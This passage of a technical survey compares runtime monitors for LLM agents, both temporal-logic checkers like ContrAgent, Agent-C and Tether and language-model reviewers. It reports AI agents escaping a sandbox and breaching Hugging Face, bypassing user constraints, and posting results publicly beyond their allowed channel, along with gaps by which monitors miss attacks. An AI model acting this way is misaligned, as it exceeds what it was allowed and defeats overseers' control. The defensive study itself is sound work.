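Designers of later systems most often compare their work with AgentSpec. Each AgentSpec rule has a triggering event, conditions on the current context, and an action to take. For the records agent, the trigger would be an attempted deletion, the condition would be that no approval is in force, and the action would be to stop the call. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) classes AgentSpec with systems that judge each call in isolation. If that is right, another program has to track approvals and revocations and supply the rule with the current approval status.

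ContrAgent makes the history part of the rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, write each requirement as a *contract*, which consists of an assumption about the agent's surroundings and a guarantee about the agent. Both are formulas in finite-trace LTL. Their atomic propositions test, for example, whether the agent calls a certain tool, whether an argument, result or message matches a text pattern, or how many calls the agent has made so far. ContrAgent compiles each contract into a deterministic automaton, so no language model takes part in the checking. A contract for the deletion rule could be:

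- **Assumption:** every answer from the approval service has a valid signature.
- **Guarantee:** (¬delete W approve) ∧ G(revoke → (¬delete W approve)).

The contract becomes *idle* once no continuation can satisfy the assumption. It *fails* if no continuation can satisfy the guarantee while the assumption can still be satisfied. Otherwise it is *active*. In live use, ContrAgent blocks the first event that makes a contract idle or failed. An unsigned answer from the approval service therefore also stops the agent, but the *idle* verdict shows that the agent was not at fault.

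On a stored log, the same definitions can hide a violation. An idle contract excuses the agent for the entire run, so after one unsigned answer, no unauthorised deletion counts against the agent. The earlier formula (G up) → G authorised had the same flaw, because one outage excused the agent permanently. An auditor should investigate every idle contract, or move the condition into the guarantee, where it can apply at each step.

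Xiao and colleagues prove that live checks and checks of the stored log agree on failures if the contract's assumption holds and its guarantee is a safety property. The two can differ on a response rule without a deadline, because the live monitor never blocks anything under such a rule, but the contract fails if the log ends with a request unanswered.

Xiao and colleagues report that, on four benchmarks, ContrAgent was competitive with language-model judges, trained classifiers and other guardrails, and that its delay per call was orders of magnitude shorter. "Competitive" is a modest claim, and two of the three authors are affiliated with the company Sponsio Labs, so a test by an outside team would be useful.

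### Checking a call while the model writes it

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks a tool call before the model has finished generating it. The paper's main example comes from τ-bench, the set of airline and retail tasks in which Kekatos and colleagues found real confirmations. In the example, a shop's agent must identify the customer before doing anything else. The rule for looking up an order, written in Agent-C's language, requires that an earlier call successfully searched for the user by email and that the user it found owns the order.

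Agent-C translates such rules into first-order logic and checks whether the trace would still comply if the proposed call were added. It does this with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions on numbers, strings and other data can all be true together. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C makes that output less likely and has the model generate again, until the call complies or the retries run out. With an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, it can go back to the middle of a call and change a single argument. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C regenerates the whole call.

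The rules can also query the tools' current data. One τ-bench policy allows a refund only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, and Agent-C looks up the original method in the order record. For the deletion rule, Agent-C could check in the database whether an approval for the record is in force. The monitor would then get the right answer even if it had started late or lost a revocation. The check and the deletion would still have to be a single atomic operation.

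The table compares Agent-C with AgentSpec and with DynaGuard, a guardrail in which a second language model judges the agent's output:

| Guardrail | Compliance, average over open-weight models | Retail tasks completed within the rules, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.79% | 25.52% |
| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.57% |
| AgentSpec | 82.27% | 37.39% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.31% |

Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5, both commercial models from 2025. Task completion also rose, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. When the simulated customer was malicious, Agent-C caused no harm, while some alternatives caused harm in over 20% of cases.

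Kamath and colleagues define compliance as a trace that satisfies the specification at every step, and Agent-C releases only calls that keep the trace compliant. Its score of 100% is therefore evidence that the program works as designed, but not that the specification expresses everything the shop wanted. The completion figures count a task only if the agent finishes it and follows the policy. An unguarded agent that refunds the wrong card gets no credit for the task, so part of the gain may come from tasks that the agent used to finish by breaking a rule.

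The AgentSpec figures come from the designers of a rival system and depend on how well that team's AgentSpec rules captured the policy.

### Estimating the chance of a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that rules like AgentSpec's often react too late. Its example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Once the ten minutes are over, the robot has already broken the rule, so a useful monitor would intervene while it could still get back in time.

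ProbGuard describes the agent's situation with a list of yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs and turns the counts into probabilities. For example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard also adds a small constant to the count of every transition that experts consider possible, so that an accident missing from the recordings does not get a probability of zero. These probabilities form a *Markov chain*, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one.

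From the chain, the monitor computes the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if it falls below a threshold. Suppose that after a revocation, recorded runs of the records agent ended without further incident 60% of the time, received a new approval 30% of the time and continued with an unauthorised deletion 10% of the time. While an approval was in force, 80% of runs ended safely and 20% had a revocation next. If u is the chance of an eventual unauthorised deletion after a revocation, and a is the chance while an approval is in force, then

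**u = 0.1 + 0.3a and a = 0.2u**

so u is about 10.6% and a about 2.1%. With a threshold of 95% for staying safe, the monitor would intervene at the revocation, before the agent had tried to delete anything. For this rule that would be a mistake, because a checkpoint can block the deletion itself and leave the other nine runs in ten alone. Prediction makes sense when blocking the last step is too late, as with the water tank or a car approaching an obstacle.

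In published tests on simulated household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65.37% and kept 80.4% of an unmonitored agent's task completion. Halting the agent under the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 93.60% but left more tasks unfinished. In driving scenarios, warnings came up to 15.84 seconds before a violation at a threshold that gave no false alarms, and up to 38.66 seconds before at stricter thresholds. The check took less than 50 milliseconds for household agents and about 100 milliseconds for driving.

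The list of statements limits how accurate the estimate can be. If the robot's list does not record how long it has been away, one minute and nine minutes away count as the same state and get the same risk. Wang and colleagues also analyse how many recordings the monitor needs for its probabilities to be close to the true ones with high confidence. Their analysis accounts for sampling error, but not for a new version of the language model, which may behave differently from the one recorded.

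### Following data through a command's effects

An agent that writes software works mostly by running shell commands, and the text of a command often doesn't reveal what it will do. Tether, from a team at Google, Google DeepMind and two universities, finds out by running the command in isolation:

1. Tether runs the command on a disposable layer over the file system and holds back its network requests.
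2. It records the command's *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system, and translates them into 11 kinds of action, such as read, copy and upload.
3. It checks each action against the policy.
4. If the policy allows everything, Tether keeps the changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether's rules have no temporal operators. The history is in *labels* attached to files, network addresses and the agent's own working memory. In one example, the agent may upload a status report but must not upload a list of the company's servers:

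| Step | What the agent does | Report's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | uploads the report | public | allowed |
| 2 | copies the server list over the report | sensitive | allowed |
| 3 | uploads the report | sensitive | **denied** |

Steps 1 and 3 are the same command, just as the third and fifth events of the deletion log are the same call. Each copy carries the label of its original, so one rule covers a chain of copies of any length. Covering such chains in MFOTL would require a recursive definition, which only an extension of the logic provides.

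The policy language is built into Lean, a proof assistant like Isabelle. The team proved general facts about the language, such as that adding a permissive rule never cancels another rule's denial. For the 24-rule policy in their tests, they also proved seven invariants that hold for runs of any length. One is that if the agent starts without secret data, no data labelled "secret" ever enters its memory. They proved this mainly by induction. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network can raise the label on the agent's memory, and the policy denies both when the source is secret, so each permitted step keeps the label at "sensitive" or below. A language model helped write the proofs, but Lean checks that they are valid.

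All of this concerns the abstract actions. The team tested whether Tether translates system calls into the right actions, but did not prove that it does. They generated random chains of file operations, carried out each chain in many different ways, and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. They also had another language model try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions as the team fixed the faults it exposed.

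Where the translation can't be exact, it is conservative. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if the script wrote only the date. This produces some false alarms.

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do real administration and programming tasks, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and flagged 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). In 50 of these, the agent had edited a protected file that the task did not mention, for instance while installing a package. In 7, it had contacted an undeclared host. In the other 17, it had run a command such as a whole-disk search, which opens secret files even if nobody looks at their contents. The team considers the first two groups correct denials, though users may disagree when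 a denial interrupts an installation.

Two choices make these results look better than they otherwise would. The 344 attacks include only those in which Tether could capture and interpret every action, which excludes attacks that work through content alone. The team also refined the policy on traces from the same benchmarks until it no longer blocked too many harmless runs, so unfamiliar tasks may well produce more false alarms.

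### What each guarantee depends on

Each of these systems can enforce a rule perfectly and still allow the harm the rule was meant to prevent if the rule is wrong or the events are mislabeled. Ferrando's conditions for prevention also apply, including the requirement that every effect pass through the checkpoint.

| System | Rules | Observes | On a violation | Depends especially on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
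| AgentSpec | trigger, conditions, action | the agent's actions | takes the action in the rule | an accurate record of the context |
| ContrAgent | finite-trace LTL contracts | tool calls, results and messages | blocks the call | text patterns that match the right events |
| Agent-C | before-and-after rules with data | calls during generation | has the model try again | correct data from the tools |
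| ProbGuard | a set of unsafe states | yes-or-no statements about the situation | prompts or halts the agent | recordings that resemble future runs |
| Tether | rules on labelled data | system calls and network requests | discards the command's effects | correct initial labels and translation |

The results reported here for ContrAgent, Agent-C, ProbGuard and Tether all come from the teams that built these systems. No two teams used the same tests, so the systems can't be ranked by their headline percentages.

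Errors in labelling events can also do more damage in a temporal monitor than in a check on single actions, because one error can affect many later decisions. Suppose a program that looks for approvals in chat messages wrongly detects an approval in 1 of every 200 messages that contain none. Over 50 such messages, the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. One false approval would permit every deletion until the next revocation.

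### Language models as monitors

The large AI laboratories mostly use language models to monitor their agents. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one advanced agent now typically reviews another's actions and the reasoning text in which that other agent plans them. Logicians such as Bauer and colleagues use "monitorability" for a property of a formula, but AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses it for the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

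OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives reasons for monitoring whole runs that are close to the case for temporal logic. It describes failures that appeared when OpenAI staff used a model built to work alone for very long periods. Checks on single actions fell short because each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reviews the entire run for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and ask the user to review it. On a small set of replayed cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misconduct, and OpenAI judged the misses to be of low severity, though it gives no percentages. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since been tuning it to interrupt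 less often.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI had a four-layer monitoring system by October 2026. Small classifiers first examine the model's internal activity. A language model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and if it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent reconstructs the sequence of events. Serious cases go to human responders. A random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer also gets a closer look. If a behaviour recurs in 60 separate pieces of that activity, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 95%, but the sample offers little protection against a single harmful action. Activity from frontier training runs and internal coding agents goes straight to the language model.

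These checks run at the end of each turn and when the agent condenses its earlier work, so they generally come after the action. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in a replay of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the breach itself. In a separate incident in September, the alert took less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. These delays are short enough for responding to an intrusion that unfolds over a day, but too long for preventing a deletion that takes a fraction of a second.

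### The two kinds of monitor on the same runs

Sistla and colleagues also tested Auto Mode, a feature of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code in which a language model reviews commands before they run. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer, once with the default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions. The last column applies the earlier assumption that 1% of an organisation's runs are attacks.

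| Monitor | Attacks stopped (of 344) | Harmless runs flagged (of 1,590) | Share of alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) | 18% |
| Auto Mode, default rules | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) | 9% |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) | 21% |

All three are far better than the 2.4% for the general rules that Kekatos and colleagues replayed, although the benchmarks differ. About four in five alarms from the best of the three would still be false.

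The totals combine benchmarks with very different results. With default rules, Auto Mode flagged 35.3% of harmless runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 5.7% on LinuxArena. On LinuxArena, Auto Mode with the policy stopped 143 of 145 attacks and flagged 1.7% of harmless runs, while Tether stopped all 145 and flagged 5.0%. An organisation with many harmless runs and patient reviewers might reasonably prefer either system. The comparison favours Tether because its designers chose the runs that Tether could interpret.

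Auto Mode sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. When its instructions included the policy, it was inconsistent about requests to hosts that the policy did not allow. A temporal monitor always gives the same verdict on the same trace, so an engineer can find the cause of an error and fix it permanently.

A ContrAgent check takes little computation because it only moves an automaton from one state to the next, whereas a reviewing model has to read the run. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests that containing autonomous models may now take substantial computing resources. Formal monitors can also add overhead. Tether has to trace every system call, which noticeably slowed its designers' experiments.

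Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of the runs in MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% of those in LinuxArena need a monitor that understands the content. An agent that puts a harmful change into a file it may edit breaks no rule about where data goes, so only a monitor that understands the code has a chance of noticing. Language models, however, did badly when a command's text did not show its effects. Tether observes those effects directly.

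**Access to reasoning.** A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can detect what the agent intends to do before it acts. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that such monitors outperform those that read only actions, and that leading models are generally but not perfectly monitorable through their reasoning. This advantage may not last, because Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in pre-release tests of new models that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than they had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). A monitor of tool calls needs complete records of what the agent does, but it does not depend on what the agent writes about its plans.

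### Using both

The simplest combination is to let a language model decide what happened and a temporal monitor decide whether it was allowed. A model could label each outgoing email as containing legal advice or not, and the rule could then require that a lawyer has reviewed it:

**G ∀m (send(m) ∧ legal_advice(m) → once reviewed(m))**

Sistla and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for content that system calls can't reveal. The guarantee then holds only as far as the labels are correct. If the model misses 2% of emails with legal advice, the rule never applies to them. The model's job is still limited to one question about one message, which is easier to test than a judgement about a whole run.

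A warning from a reviewing model can also be an event in the trace. Adding it to the deletion rule gives

**G(delete → (¬(revoke ∨ alert) S approve))**

so an alert cancels every approval until a person gives a new one. On the log "approve, read, alert, delete", the checkpoint refuses the deletion. If the alert was a false alarm, someone has to approve again, which is a small price, and the agent can carry on with its other work in the meantime. The model's uncertain judgement has an effect that everyone can predict, and the alert does not have to arrive at exactly the right moment to be useful. It only has to arrive before the deletion.

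If each monitor can instead block a run on its own, their false alarms add up. Using Tether with Auto Mode's default rules would flag between 9.7% and 14.4% of harmless runs in the table, depending on how much their false alarms overlap. It seems better to let the temporal monitor block the few irreversible actions and have the language model alert a person about everything else.

A team can also save money by using a temporal rule to select which runs the language model reads. For example, the team might request a full review only when an agent reads outside content and later contacts a new recipient. A harmful run without that sequence would go unread, so the team should also send a random sample of the remaining runs for review.

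Language models can also help formalize policies before the run. Kamath and colleagues found that leading models could translate written policies into Agent-C's language, and Tether's team used a model to draft its policy. These drafts need to be checked against test traces, like any other formula.

### Behaviour that nobody foresaw

The main objection to fixed rules is that they catch only what their writers anticipated. This objection is stronger for language-model agents, which are useful partly because they find unexpected ways to finish a task. OpenAI paused its long-running model because of failures that its evaluations had not captured, and a rule-writer would probably not have anticipated them either.

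How much this matters depends on the form of the rule. A list of bans does fail in this way, because a rule that forbids one particular deletion tool allows every other way of deleting a record. The running rule instead forbids all deletions except those with approval. Its author does not have to predict why the agent might delete a record, who might have persuaded it to, or which steps would come before, because the monitor only has to recognise a deletion when one happens.

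In one of OpenAI's cases, a model that was supposed to share its results only on the company's Slack also published them on a public website. A rule that permits posting only to listed destinations would have forbidden this without anyone having to predict the website. But the model had also got around its sandbox restrictions, so the rule would have helped only if the checkpoint covered the route the model took. A monitor that observes effects, as Tether does, is more likely to cover that route than one that reads tool names.

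A permission rule covers an action that its writers anticipated, even if the agent reaches it by a route they didn't. The rule doesn't protect a file that nobody labeled, and it can't detect harmful behavior within the agent's permissions. An agent may give a customer bad advice, write a misleading summary or introduce a subtle fault into a program without taking any forbidden action.

Permission rules also stop harmless behaviour that nobody foresaw. Most of Tether's false alarms occurred when the agent edited a protected file for an ordinary reason that the task description did not mention. The broader an agent's job is, the more such exceptions there will be, and the more often someone has to decide whether to grant them. This is usually acceptable for deleting records, making payments or changing access rights, because these actions are rare and an organisation would want a person to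 answer for them anyway, but approving every file that a programming agent edits in a day would be too much work.
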